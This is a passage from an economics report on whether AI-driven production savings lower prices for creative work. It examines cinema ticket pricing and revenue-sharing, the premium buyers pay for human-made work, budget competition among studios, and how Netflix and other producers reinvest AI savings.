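Chen and Riordan describe price-increasing competition as unexceptional in theory, but *Price Increasing Competition?*, an experimental test of the theory, found it only rarely in laboratory markets. The spread of buyers' values affected prices in the predicted direction, but sellers often competed harder than the theory assumes, whatever the spread. Such behaviour could easily cancel an effect of 1 percent, like the one for the $3 novel. The experiment tested the effect of buyers' tastes, so it is not evidence against the arguments about loyal buyers or costly search.

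Two 2026 models of markets with both human and AI content also predict lower prices for human work. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* simulates a market in which the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 when AI work goes on sale at 1.10. The share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14 to 48 percent. The paper reports a 72 percent fall in the average price, but its prices and market shares imply a fall of 42 percent.

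Human creators cut their prices in this model because all consumers agree that human work is better and differ only in how much they will pay for quality. Some of the creators' customers would therefore switch to AI if the price gap grew, and none would refuse AI work however cheap it was. The search cost rises with the volume of AI works but is the same whichever work a consumer buys. It drives some people out of the market without making those who stay less willing to switch sellers, so Stiglitz's effect cannot occur.

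In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, free AI answers force producers to cut prices before any reader switches to AI. The readers best matched to a producer benefit first, because other producers were poor alternatives for them and they had been paying the most. This result depends on producers charging each reader a different price. If the writer in the first example could do that, fans would have been paying $10 before the substitute arrived, so losing the casual readers would give the writer no reason to charge fans more.

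The price of human work can rise if the same company also sells AI work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sets one price for creators' content and another for the output of an AI system trained on that content. Creators who leave take their training data with them, so if the platform doesn't pay for the data, it has to keep creators' prices low enough for them to make sales and stay. As the AI improves, the platform raises the AI price and keeps the creators' price the same.

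If the platform must share its AI revenue with creators, they can afford to stay even if nobody buys their work. The platform then raises the price of creators' content to steer customers to the AI. The AI matches customers' tastes more closely, and the platform can charge them the most they are willing to pay for it. The price of human work keeps rising as the AI improves, until the AI serves the whole market. Creators earn more, but consumers are worse off. Independent creators who set their own prices would not raise them this way, because they would lose sales without receiving the platform's share of the AI revenue.

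### What people pay for human-made work

Many people say they value human work more, and if they do, that would help creators keep their prices up against cheap AI substitutes. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, though they didn't have to pay anything.

In December 2024, Abel and Johnson (2025, *AI Bias for Creative Writing*) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. Half were led to believe that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from AI. Participants then stated how much of a real 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The researchers drew a price at random. Only people who had offered at least that much could buy the ending, and they paid the drawn price, so nobody could gain by misstating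 what the ending was worth to them.

Readers offered about 18 cents on average, and the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1 percent), which was not statistically significant. But readers who saw the AI label rated the story clearly lower, and 36.6 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Even among those who said this, the label made no significant difference to offers.

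This is good evidence that stated premiums can be much larger than the premiums people actually pay, but it doesn't show that the premium is zero everywhere. The sums were tiny, and participants made their offers after they had started the story. Someone choosing a novel in a shop might reject it because of the label before reading a page.

The premium may also differ between kinds of work. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a working paper by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement in which people were willing to pay less for AI-generated music once they knew its origin. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, reports that consumers are passing over the AI-generated assets flooding marketplaces in favour of human-made products, but this doesn't measure how much more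 they would pay for human-made work.

AI work might also make human work seem more valuable by comparison. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes an experiment in which participants saw paintings labelled as made by a person or by AI, supposedly for sale at a private gallery. According to Columbia Business School, people did not value the same work more highly unless something in front of them mentioned AI. If buyers behaved this way with their own money, the arrival of AI would raise demand for human work. However, these were stated valuations, and the experiments with money and story endings give reason to doubt that the whole effect would reach prices.

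Buyers can pay a premium for human work only if they believe a person made it. Most of the experiments reviewed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) label the work as human or AI, so they don't show what people believe about unlabeled work. When AI use isn't disclosed, as in Ginsburg and Dhillon's sample, an AI novel that readers take for human work can sell at the same price as a human-written one.

The premium for human work can grow without human work becoming more expensive. If a hand-drawn portrait stays at $60 while the price of an AI portrait falls from $50 to $5, the premium rises from $10 to $55.

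## Why cinema ticket prices do not follow production costs

A cinema usually charges the same for a film that cost $15 million to make as for one that cost $150 million, whereas a hand-drawn portrait can cost many times as much as an AI one. *Introducing Price Competition at the Box Office* (Reynolds, 2013) gives the example of two 2010 films with those budgets, *The King's Speech* and *The Last Airbender*. They took about $135 million and $131 million in domestic ticket sales, and tickets for the same kind of screening cost the same for both.

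In the first half of the twentieth century, studios graded films A, B or C by budget, stars and story, and admission prices followed the grade. Tickets for big "event" films still cost more in the 1960s. *Uniform prices for differentiated goods* (Orbach and Einav, 2007) reports that American cinemas have charged one price for all films since the early 1970s. This is puzzling because cinemas could have earned more by varying prices with demand.

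Even if a cinema priced each film separately, it would have little reason to base those prices on production costs. By opening night those costs are sunk, like the first-copy cost of a novel. The best price depends on how many people want to see the film and on how the cinema splits ticket revenue with the distributor, the company that supplies the film.

### How cinemas and distributors share the money

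*Antitrust and Pricing in the Motion Picture Industry* (Orbach, 2004) describes the usual contract between distributors and cinemas. The cinema first keeps an agreed sum for rent and other overheads. For the first week or two, the distributor takes 70 to 90 percent of what remains, and the cinema's share rises after that. Distributors received 55 percent of ticket sales on average. AMC Entertainment, the largest cinema chain, took $2,652.8 million in admissions in 2025 and paid $1,275.2 million, or 48 percent of that, for films (*Form 8-K*, 2026).

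Cinemas also sell snacks, and they don't share that money with distributors. In 2025, AMC sold $7.62 of food and drink per visitor and spent about $1.49 on the supplies, which left roughly $6. A cinema therefore gains from a full house even when tickets are cheap, while the distributor gains only from ticket sales.

Suppose 1,200 people would see a film at $12, and each dollar off the price would bring in 100 more people. The distributor takes half of ticket sales, and the cinema makes $6 on each viewer's snacks.

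| Ticket price | Viewers | Distributor's income | Cinema's income | Cinema's income if it must pay at least $6 per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1,800 | $5,400 | $16,200 | $10,800 |
| $9 | 1,500 | $6,750 | $15,750 | $13,500 |
| $12 | 1,200 | $7,200 | $14,400 | $14,400 |

The cinema would like to charge $6 and the distributor would like it to charge $12. The last column shows how the distributor can get the cinema to charge $12 without setting the price. Many contracts contain a per-capita requirement, a minimum payment for each person who watches the film. With a minimum of $6, the cinema makes the most money by charging $12, whatever the film's budget.

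### Why every film costs the same

The conflict over snacks explains why distributors resist low prices, but not why tickets to a hit and a flop cost the same. Orbach asked industry executives, scholars and journalists why this happens, and examined each of their explanations.

Several of the executives said that the major distributors oppose variable pricing and act against it, and some direct evidence supports them. When the entrepreneur Stelios Haji-Ioannou set up easyCinema, which was to match prices to demand, the distributor United International Pictures wrote that it should not begin a business relationship with him. In 2001 the distribution chief of DreamWorks said that the studio couldn't tell cinemas what to charge but could put per-capita requirements in its contracts. There is much less evidence that distributors created the uniform price. Higher prices for big films soon disappeared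 after *The Godfather* opened at ordinary prices in 1972 and became the highest-grossing film up to that time. Orbach thinks it implausible that every cinema independently chose the ordinary price for that film, but found no specific proof that its distributor, Paramount, intervened.

Orbach also blames the law. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1948, court orders known as the Paramount decrees barred distributors from setting admission prices and required them to license films one at a time. Orbach argues that distributors who could no longer set prices openly came to rely on a uniform price, which regulators find harder to detect as interference. A court has since ended the decrees. *The Paramount Decrees and Block Booking* (2020) reports that the government saw no reason to expect distributors to collude to restore uniform terms. Six years later, cinemas still usually charge one standard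 price, so the decrees can't be sustaining the practice now, although they may have helped to establish it.

Cinemas may avoid higher prices because customers would see them as unfair. Coca-Cola drew heavy criticism for a vending machine that adjusted its prices to the weather. But customers rarely object to discounts, so a cinema could raise its standard price a little and discount unpopular films. Orbach concludes that the uniform price seems fair mainly because people are used to it.

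A film's success is partly predictable, which weakens another common explanation for uniform ticket prices, that nobody can tell which films will succeed. Between 1985 and 1999, the correlation between a film's budget and its ticket sales was 0.5 to 0.7 in every year, high enough to tell many likely hits from the rest. Uncertainty about a particular film also doesn't explain why cinemas once charged the same in the summer as in the slow season. The worry that a cheap ticket would make people think the film was bad could well matter, but nobody had tested it when Orbach wrote.

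If films had different prices, cinemas would also need staff to stop people from buying a cheaper ticket and walking into a higher-priced film. This need can't have caused the change in the 1970s, because most American cinemas had a single screen then. In 1979, 9,021 indoor cinemas had 13,331 screens in total. It is also a weak explanation today, since cinemas sell premium and standard tickets in the same building and keep the audiences apart.

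Distributors' resistance to discounts is the best supported of these explanations, with evidence from both contracts and interviews. But it doesn't explain why cinemas rarely charge more for hits, since that would usually raise distributors' income too. Habit and the fear of annoying customers probably matter more in the case of hits, though the evidence for them is mostly opinion.

### Experiments with variable prices

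The boldest American trial was in 1970, when several cinemas in Washington cut their weekday prices by 67 percent. According to Orbach's account, which Reynolds quotes, ticket revenue rose significantly and popcorn sales more than doubled. For revenue to rise at a third of the price, a cinema must sell more than three times as many tickets, which implies a demand elasticity above one. But some of the additional viewers would otherwise have gone to another cinema, or to the same one on a Saturday, so demand for cinema as a whole was probably less elastic. Chains that revived discount days in the 1980s and 1990s also had good results, but they abandoned the discount days because per-capita requirements made them unprofitable.

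Prices for individual films have varied more often abroad. Orbach lists a 67 percent premium for *Jurassic Park* in Japan, the same premium for advance tickets to *Titanic* in Poland, and a 45 percent discount, meant to attract young people, on advance tickets to an *Austin Powers* film in Japan. In 2022 AMC charged $1 to $1.50 more for *The Batman* than for other films at many of its American cinemas. In each case, the price followed expected demand. These were not controlled experiments, so they show that audiences will tolerate different prices but not how much the cinemas gained.

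Reynolds argues that ticket prices should depend mainly on what each film cost to make and market, partly because budgets help predict demand and partly because customers accept cost as a fair reason for a price. The first argument weakens if AI makes production cheaper. A film that looks the same but costs half as much to make attracts the same audience, so its lower budget doesn't indicate lower demand, and a cinema that cut the ticket price in line with the budget would usually lose money.

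Variable pricing could even raise ticket prices for some films that were cheap to make. In an example from Reynolds's article, 150 people would pay $10 for a film with broad appeal, and 50 of them would pay $25 for a niche film. At a uniform price of $10, the niche film would take $500. At $25, it would take $1,250 (the article mistakenly says $1,500), whatever it cost to make.

### How much cheaper production could take off a ticket

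If cinemas and distributors did pass on a saving, its size would set a limit on the price cut:

largest percentage fall in price = share of the price that pays for the cost × percentage cut in the cost × fraction passed on.

AMC's average American ticket cost $12.78 in 2025. If its worldwide film costs are a fair guide, the cinema kept 52 percent and the distributor received the rest. The last averages that Hollywood's trade association published, for 2007, were $70.8 million for making a major studio's film and $35.9 million for marketing and distributing it. Dividing the distributor's share in the same proportion assigns roughly two-thirds to production and one-third to marketing and distribution, though the figures are old.

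| Part of the ticket | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | $6.60 | 52% |
| Distribution and marketing | $2.10 | 16% |
| Making the film | $4.10 | 32% |

If the cost of making the film falls by half and viewers get the whole saving, the ticket price falls by 32 percent × 0.5 × 1, or 16 percent, from $12.78 to about $10.74. If viewers get half of the saving, the price falls by 8 percent. Even if the film cost nothing to make, the price would fall by no more than 32 percent, because the cinema would still need staff and a building, and the distributor would still have to advertise.

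These limits are generous because they assume that the distributor makes no profit and that ticket sales have to repay the entire budget. Films also earn money from streaming and television. If those sales repay half the budget, halving the budget could save viewers at most 8 percent.

The limit also varies between films. The budget of *The King's Speech* was 11 percent of its domestic ticket sales, so halving it could have lowered the price by at most 5.6 percent, or about 70 cents on a $12.78 ticket. *The Last Airbender* cost more to make than it earned in domestic ticket sales. Even if the distributor's entire 48 percent of the ticket price had gone towards the budget, halving that budget would have saved no more than 24 percent of the price. Cheaper production could therefore lower the price more for an expensive spectacle than for a cheap drama, but under uniform pricing tickets to both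 would still cost the same.

Ticket buyers are likely to receive only a small fraction of the saving, because it is on the first copy of a film. The saving could still lower prices indirectly, if studios made more films and cinemas had to compete harder to fill seats. MediaPost reports that wide releases in American cinemas rose from 94 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, with 115 expected in 2026. But more films don't give a local cinema new competitors, and studios may find it harder to get additional films shown because there are fewer screens. Mondello (2026), in *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing*, reports that North America had 44,283 screens at the end of 2019 and that more than 7,000 had closed permanently by the end of 2025. Studios may also spend the saving on bigger films or on stars.

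### From film prints to digital copies

The cost of a cinema copy of a film has already fallen sharply once. Around 2010, a 35-millimetre print of a feature film cost roughly $1,500, while a digital copy on a hard drive cost about $150. Most American cinemas switched to digital projection between 2009 and 2013.

Distributors had always paid for the prints, so they would have received the saving, while cinemas had to pay around $70,000 for each new projector. The two sides solved this with a virtual print fee. For up to about ten years, the distributor paid this fee, often about $850, towards the projector each time it booked a film onto a converted screen. At that rate, about 82 bookings covered the cost of a projector, which took about five years if the screen got a new film every three weeks.

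Suppose a film sold 10 million tickets at $8 and needed 3,000 copies. The costs per ticket would have been as follows.

| Cost per ticket | Film prints | Digital, with the fee | Digital, after the fee ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 45 cents | 4.5 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Virtual print fee | – | 25.5 cents | – |
| Total | 45 cents | 30 cents | 4.5 cents |

Prints made up 5.6 percent of the ticket price. Their cost fell by 90 percent, which could have lowered the price by at most 5 percent, or about 40 cents. While the fee lasted, the distributor kept only 15 cents of that saving, and the rest paid for equipment. After the fee ended, the distributor kept the whole saving unless it agreed to take a smaller share of ticket sales.

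Adjusted for inflation, ticket prices hardly changed. The cinema owners' trade association put the average American ticket at $7.89 in 2010 and $9.16 in 2019. This was a rise of 16 percent, while consumer prices rose 17 percent, so the real price fell by about 1 percent. Measured from 2009, when the average was $7.50, the real price rose by about 2 percent. The averages show no sign of a 5 percent cut, but the test is weak because surcharges for 3D films and more comfortable seats also affected them.

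Cheaper copies were unlikely to have a large effect on ticket prices, because one print served every viewer in an auditorium, so selling another ticket never required another print. Cheaper copies encouraged distributors to open films in more cinemas at once, but gave neither distributors nor cinemas a reason to charge each viewer less.

### Ticket prices and attendance since 2019

Published figures for "the average ticket price" don't all measure the same thing. Particle.news' *2025 North American Box Office Inches Up* gives an average of $13.29 for 2025, from the research firm EntTelligence. It also reports ticket sales of $8.87 billion to $8.9 billion and 780 million admissions, or about $11.40 a ticket. The two averages probably differ because EntTelligence's covers adult tickets, as Mondello describes it, while total sales include children's, pensioners' and discounted tickets.

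| Average ticket price | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales divided by admissions | $11.40 | – |
| EntTelligence, all formats | $13.29 | above $13 |
| EntTelligence, premium formats | $17.69 | $18.46 |
| EntTelligence, standard format | – | $12.87 |
| AMC, American cinemas | $12.78 | – |
| Cinemark, American cinemas | – | $10.83 (second quarter) |

The average cinema ticket rose from $9.16 in 2019 to about $11.40 in 2025, an increase of 24 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 26 percent over the same six years, so the average ticket cost about the same in real terms. Ticket prices have risen faster recently. AMC's average American ticket went up by 4.6 percent in 2025, and Cinemark's by 4.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Mondello gives a larger increase of over 40 percent, from around $9 in 2019 to more than $13 in 2026, but only the 2019 figure covers all tickets.

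Premium screens, such as IMAX, account for some of this. At Cinemark they make up 6 percent of auditoriums but brought in nearly 15 percent of ticket sales in that quarter (Sataua and Lichtenberg, *Hollywood's 'new business model' comes into view*, 2026). Advanced Television's *Cinemas evolving into broader entertainment destinations* (2026) puts premium formats at about 16 percent of North American admissions. If 16 percent of viewers pay $18.46 and the rest pay $12.87, the average is $13.76, which is 89 cents, or about 7 percent, more than if everyone bought a standard ticket. Viewers who move to a premium screen are buying a different product, so that part of the increase is not a higher price for the same one.

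Cinema attendance has fallen much more than real ticket prices have changed. North American cinemas sold 547.1 million tickets up to mid-August 2026, 31 percent fewer than the 795.9 million sold in the same part of 2019. Summer ticket sales set a record of $4.765 billion, but after inflation they were 17 percent below 2019. In Gulf Times' *The US box office is booming* (2026), S&P Global analyst Wade Holden attributes most of cinemas' revenue growth "for a long while now" to higher prices for tickets and snacks. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European cinema attendance dropped by 5.5% in 2025, with stable box-office figures* (2026) reports the same pattern in Europe, where the average ticket rose from €7.6 to €8.1 that year, so revenue fell by only 0.6 percent.

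After television arrived, American cinema audiences shrank and ticket sales fell from $1.7 billion in 1946 to $942 million in 1962, yet the average admission price rose. Orbach attributes the increase partly to the disappearance of cheap B and C films and partly to the remaining audience being less sensitive to price. By one estimate from 1956, the 7 percent of adults who went more than once a week provided almost 44 percent of ticket revenue. This resembles the case of a novelist who loses casual readers to a cheap substitute and charges the remaining fans more.

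Today's audience fits this pattern less closely. In surveys by S&P Global (2025), 70 percent of American adults who use the internet had been to a cinema in the past year, about the same share as in 2019. Casual viewers have therefore not stopped going altogether, but people go less often, mainly because of cost, according to their own answers. Lower prices might well bring these viewers in more often, as the Washington cinemas found in 1970, but the distributor would receive a share of the revenue from the cheaper tickets and none from the popcorn.

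## Where production savings go in film, television and games

A studio that halves the cost of a film and sells tickets at the usual price has money left over. Competition may force it to spend that money on a better film, or the owner of something the film needs, such as a star's time or a famous character, may charge more. In either case, the saving is used up without lowering ticket prices.

### Competition through bigger budgets

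In film, the studio largely chooses the cost of the first copy, which this report has so far treated as set by technology. Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, separates the set-up costs that every firm must pay from the sunk costs that a firm takes on to attract buyers, such as advertising and product improvement. *Trade, Endogenous Quality, and Welfare in Motion Pictures* (Ferreira, Petrin and Waldfogel, 2012) attributes the quality of films entirely to sunk costs. Quality here, as in Sutton, means whatever raises demand, so a car chase counts if audiences want one.

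A contest model, simpler than Sutton's own, shows why cheaper production need not reduce spending. Four studios release one film each and share $1 billion of revenue. If one studio spends 1 percent more, its revenue rises by 1.25 percent relative to each rival's. Each studio raises its budget until another dollar of spending brings in only a dollar of revenue, which happens when

budget = 1.25 × share of revenue × (1 − share of revenue) × total revenue.

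Each of the four studios takes in a quarter of the revenue, $250 million, and spends $234 million. If AI halved the cost of everything on screen, each could make the same film for $117 million. But a studio that kept spending $234 million while its rivals cut back would have twice as much on screen and would take much of their audience. The cost of effects does not appear in the formula, because a saving available to all four studios gives none of them an advantage. All four therefore keep spending $234 million and make more lavish films.

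Budgets in this model grow in proportion to the market, so if total revenue doubles, each studio spends $469 million. A fifth studio would reduce every studio's profit to zero, and a sixth would make them all lose money, however large the market became. If audiences responded less strongly, so that 1 percent more spending raised relative revenue by only 0.5 percent, a growing market would keep attracting new studios. Similarly, Sutton's main prediction is that a few big firms can continue to dominate a large market if buyers reward quality strongly enough.

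Berry and Waldfogel (2003), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, tested how market size affects product quality by comparing newspapers and restaurants across American cities. Newspaper quality depends mainly on fixed costs, and larger cities had better newspapers, but the market was not divided among many of them. Larger cities also had a wider range of restaurants, whose quality depends mainly on spending on each meal, and each restaurant had a small share of the market.

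Hollywood partly fits the contest model, which predicts that production spending grows at the same rate as the market. In *How Hollywood survived*, Bakker estimates that between 1948 and 2018 the market for Hollywood films grew fifteenfold after inflation and production spending grew fivefold, while the variety of films shrank by 30 percent. This happened even though entering the industry had become much cheaper. Bakker finds that competition through budgets explains the lasting dominance of a few studios better than collusion does. Marketing may account for some of the shortfall in production spending, and audiences may respond less to extra spending once budgets are large.

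Viewers do benefit from this kind of competition. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that about half of what viewers outside the United States gain from international film trade comes from the bigger budgets a world market can support. When producers spend a saving on making a better film and the ticket price stays the same, the quality-adjusted price falls.

### Budgets after digital cameras and computer effects

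Film-making equipment has become cheaper before. When the director Jon Erwin started out in the 1990s, a digital camera cost $3,000 and a 35-millimetre film camera $300,000, according to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*. Yet the average budget rose from about $38 million in 2000 to $87 million in 2021 in a sample of 4,664 films compiled by the film researcher Stephen Follows. He puts the increase at roughly 50 percent after inflation. The blog Observations on film art (2009) named computer effects and star salaries as the main causes of higher budgets. By then, effects could account for half the cost of an effects-heavy film.

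The timing fits less well, because the average was back below $40 million in the mid-2010s, well after digital cameras had become common, and most of the rise came later. The sample also includes only films with a published budget. In *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore*, Follows found such figures unreliable when real accounts were available for comparison.

Competition for subscribers among streaming companies better explains the later rise. In *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (Lake, 2025), former Showtime executive Rob Rosenberg says that new streaming services sometimes paid ten times what they needed to win a project. One episode of *Stranger Things* cost $30 million. Spending then fell as investors began to demand profits. Prof G Media reports that the average budget of each year's ten top-grossing films peaked at $272 million in 2022, adjusted for inflation,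 and has since dropped sharply. Disney has been cutting its content budget since 2023. Most streaming services were losing money, so they used the savings to reduce their losses.

Major console games have become cheaper after inflation even as their budgets have grown. In 2023 publishers told Britain's competition authority that major games due in 2024 and 2025 typically had development budgets of $200 million or more, compared with $50 million to $150 million for those approved about five years earlier. The usual American list price of a major console game was $60 in late 2005 and $70 from 2020, and Nintendo charged $80 for *Mario Kart World* in 2025. Sixty dollars in late 2005 was worth about $98 in mid-2025, so a $70 game was 29 percent cheaper in real terms and an $80 game 18 percent cheaper. Cheaper production can't explain the fall in real prices, because each game cost more to make.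 Publishers could spread the cost over more players. Many also sell extra content inside the game, so the list price understates what some players spend.

### Stars, characters and advertising

Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* explains why a few performers can earn far more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences see lesser performers as poor substitutes, and recording or broadcasting lets one performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. If every listener values a star's performance at 50 cents more than the next best, the star can earn up to $100 more from a hall of 200 people and up to $500,000 more from a million recordings. Econlife (2023) retells Rosen's example that only a very few of about 200 comedians earned a lot.

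Performers can earn enormous fees without mass reproduction, however. The soprano Jenny Lind earned almost $4,000 a concert in America in the 1850s, before recording or amplification. ArtsJournal (2015) puts this at about $2 million today, relative to average incomes.

Whether a star or the owner of a famous character shares in a saving on production costs depends on what the studio could do without them. For example, a film with a famous character might bring the studio $150 million, and one with an unknown character $100 million. Each costs $90 million to make, excluding any payment for rights, until AI lowers that to $60 million.

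| | Profit with the famous character, before rights | Profit with an unknown character | Most a studio would pay for the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| After AI, no new films | $90 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| After AI, newcomers reduce unknown films' profit to $10 million | $90 million | $10 million | $80 million |

At first the owner of the famous character gains nothing, because a film with an unknown character has also become $30 million cheaper to make. The owner collects the $30 million only after other producers have entered the market and made films with unknown characters less profitable. If the new films also took $20 million of revenue from the famous character's film, the rights would be worth $60 million, and the owner would collect only a third of the saving.

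Studios can also spend production savings on advertising. Average marketing spending on a major film in the United States and Canada rose from $6.65 million in 1984 to $34.35 million in 2004, about 2.8 times as much after inflation, according to the studios' trade association. StudioDaily (2008) reports that at smaller studio divisions such as Fox Searchlight, marketing averaged $25.7 million a film in 2007, about half the average production cost. AI can make trailers cheaper to produce, but it does not increase the audience whose attention advertisers bid for. If all studios advertise more, their campaigns partly cancel out, so viewers gain less than they would if studios spent the savings on better films.

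Workers can try to claim the savings through bargaining. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) reports that the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sought penalties that would cancel the savings from AI-generated performers, which would remove the cost incentive to replace actors. Most film workers have little bargaining power now, since production jobs in Los Angeles fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026. AI is only one possible cause, and much production had already moved abroad for cheaper labour and tax rebates.

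### Work that does not get faster

William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did when it was composed. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Live performance therefore becomes more expensive relative to goods that workers make faster every year, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

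In a film, rising pay limits the savings from cheaper effects. A $100 million budget might be split evenly between effects and people whose work takes as long as before. If effects become 75 percent cheaper over ten years and pay rises 2 percent a year faster than prices, effects will cost $12.5 million and people $61 million. The budget will have fallen by 27 percent, instead of the 37.5 percent that cheaper effects alone would save, and 83 percent of it will go to people. Making effects free would save only another 17 percent of this smaller budget.

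The argument is weaker for film than for concerts, because one recorded performance can serve a hundred million viewers. The argument also assumes that AI doesn't replace the slow work. A generated actor doesn't need a day on set, although some audiences may not accept one in place of a human actor.

### Concert prices after recorded music became cheap

The price of scarce live work can rise when copies become nearly free, as it did in popular music. Krueger (2005), in *The Economics of Real Superstars*, found that the average price of an American concert ticket rose by 82 percent between 1996 and 2003. Consumer prices rose by 17 percent, so the real increase was 56 percent. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The End of Music?*, pop stars sold 30 million tickets in 2000 but 22 million in 2003, when a quarter of seats went unsold.

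Krueger's preferred explanation for rising concert prices is that musicians used to keep tickets cheap because concerts helped sell albums, much as cinemas would like to keep tickets cheap to sell popcorn. File sharing and CD copying removed much of that incentive. Krueger named the idea after David Bowie, who had predicted that music would become like running water and that artists would have to tour.

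Suppose 10,000 people would come to a free concert, and each dollar added to the ticket price keeps 100 of them away. If each person who comes also brings the band $20 in album profits, the most profitable ticket price is $40, and 6,000 people attend. Without the album profits, the most profitable price rises to $50 and attendance falls to 5,000. Concert ticket prices also rose from 2000 to 2003, while the number of tickets sold fell.

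The size of the increase is harder to explain. With a straight-line demand curve like this one, the ticket price rises by half of the lost album profit. For a real rise of 56 percent, the lost profit per concertgoer would have to exceed the original ticket price, which seems too much for most bands. With a more strongly curved demand curve, a smaller loss would produce the same rise.

Other evidence does favour the explanation. Princeton University's *Economist Alan Krueger examines pricing of concert tickets* (2002), an early account of the research, reports that prices had risen by 74 percent for rock and pop but only 23.4 percent for jazz and blues, whose fans copied less music and bought more. Baumol's cost disease can't easily explain why prices began to climb so suddenly in 1997, or why they rose less for jazz than for rock, since jazz musicians are no more productive than rock musicians.

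The paper considers several other causes, including a growing gap between stars and everyone else, mergers among concert promoters, and bands charging prices that ticket resellers used to collect. Prices for the best seats rose fastest, which fits both the star and the reseller explanations. In slides from a later talk, Krueger (2018) also argued that musicians had underpriced the best seats, partly to avoid seeming greedy, and that audiences gradually came to accept market prices. A move away from music as a pastime could explain the fall in ticket sales, but on its own it should have lowered prices.

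Krueger's conclusion in 2005 was tentative, but in a 2013 speech he called cheap copying the primary reason for the rise (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2013). The data support cheap copying as one cause among several, and they come from the years of CDs and file sharing, before streaming.

### What studios have done with AI savings

Studios use AI mostly before and after filming. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports the use of generative AI in roughly 300 titles in 2026, most often in post-production. Axios reports that Amazon staff use AI to map out scenes before filming and to produce near-final effects on the day of the shoot. Studios also commonly use AI for rotoscoping, in which artists trace around an actor frame by frame so that they can add effects.

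The most specific saving comes from *The American Experiment*, a five-part Netflix documentary with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said this footage took half the time and half the money of other methods. But Sarandos also said that AI let the series expand in ways that "wouldn't have been feasible before", according to TVBEurope, and Netflix told shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out key sequences without AI. If film-makers would otherwise have left out a battle scene that costs $2 million without AI, making it with AI for $1 million halves the cost of the scene but adds $1 million to the budget.

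Moore reports in *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI* that reshoots and extra shots can take up to 20 percent of a budget. Netflix has bought InterPositive, a company whose tool learns from a film's own footage and generates missing shots. If the tool halved the cost of reshoots and extra shots, it would save at most 10 percent of a budget. For a film that spends half its budget on effects, halving the cost of effects would save 25 percent of the budget.

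Vendors promise much larger savings. Nikola Todorovic of Flow Studio says in *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie* (Dean, 2026) that AI can cut production costs by 95 percent. To save that much on a whole film, everything AI doesn't make cheaper, including the cast, would have to cost no more than a twentieth of the old budget.

Netflix's Ted Sarandos told investors that savings "will likely be reinvested into more content". The company spent $16.2 billion on content in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, and could spend up to $20 billion in 2026. It expects the content costs recorded in its accounts to grow by about 10 percent this year, while viewing hours grew by 2 percent in the first half. If both rates hold, the cost per hour watched will rise by about 8 percent. Live events explain part of this rise, since they take just over 5 percent of content spending but provide about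 1 percent of viewing.

Shareholders also benefit. Netflix forecasts that its operating margin will rise from 29.5 percent in 2025 to 31.5 percent in 2026, an increase worth about $1 billion on $51 billion of revenue. Higher prices and advertising contribute to the increase, so it isn't a measure of AI savings.

Smaller producers also describe putting the savings into more ambitious work. The makers of *Run to the West*, a 60-minute Korean film, used AI to finish a car explosion in ten minutes instead of the usual four to five days. They spent the time saved on chases and collapsing buildings because the director wanted to prove that blockbuster effects were possible on a small budget, according to Resonate's *Korean Filmmakers Including ‘Train To Busan’ Director Turn to AI* (2025). A film promoted as the first fully generated, studio-quality AI feature reportedly cost $70 million, and massiveflux's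 *Hollywood Gets AI-curious* quotes a Reddit user who said it hadn't saved money.

These accounts come mainly from executives addressing investors or the press. Many studios say as little as possible about AI because they fear how audiences and unions will react, so some may be keeping savings they have not announced. Still, the companies that spoke publicly all described reinvesting their savings, and none mentioned a lower price for viewers.

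### Films that cost almost nothing

Some AI films have budgets far below anything a studio could match.

| Film | What AI made | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Dreams of Violets* | Everything on screen | About $2,000 |
| *The House* | Backgrounds and effects | About $337,000 |
| *Run to the West* | Effects | 1.5 billion won (about $1.1 million) |
| *Young Washington* | Surroundings of filmed actors | About $20 million |

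The $2,000 cost of *Dreams of Violets*, a 74-minute drama about the Iranian protests of January 2026, covers only software and computing. Ash Koosha also spent roughly three months making it in a London flat. If Koosha's time were worth $5,000 a month, the film would have cost $17,000. According to the Star-Telegram, the Korean company CJ ENM says that *The House* cost at most a fifth as much as a comparable conventional film, which implies a conventional cost of at least $1.7 million. Al Bayan's *فيلم يحقق 78.5 مليون دولار وفورات تكلفة* (2026) describes a two-hour fantasy film made for $1.5 million instead of $80 million. But nobody made the $80 million version, and the two might not have attracted the same audience.

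AI fees are not always trivial either. Money Today (2026) reports that the makers of *Stellar*, a 90-minute Korean film made entirely with AI, spent more than 500 million won on AI fees, which matches Studio Meta-K's estimate in the first section. If AI companies stopped subsidising their prices and charged ten times as much, the film's fees would reach $3.66 million, about the production budget of an average Asian film, according to Фильм Про.

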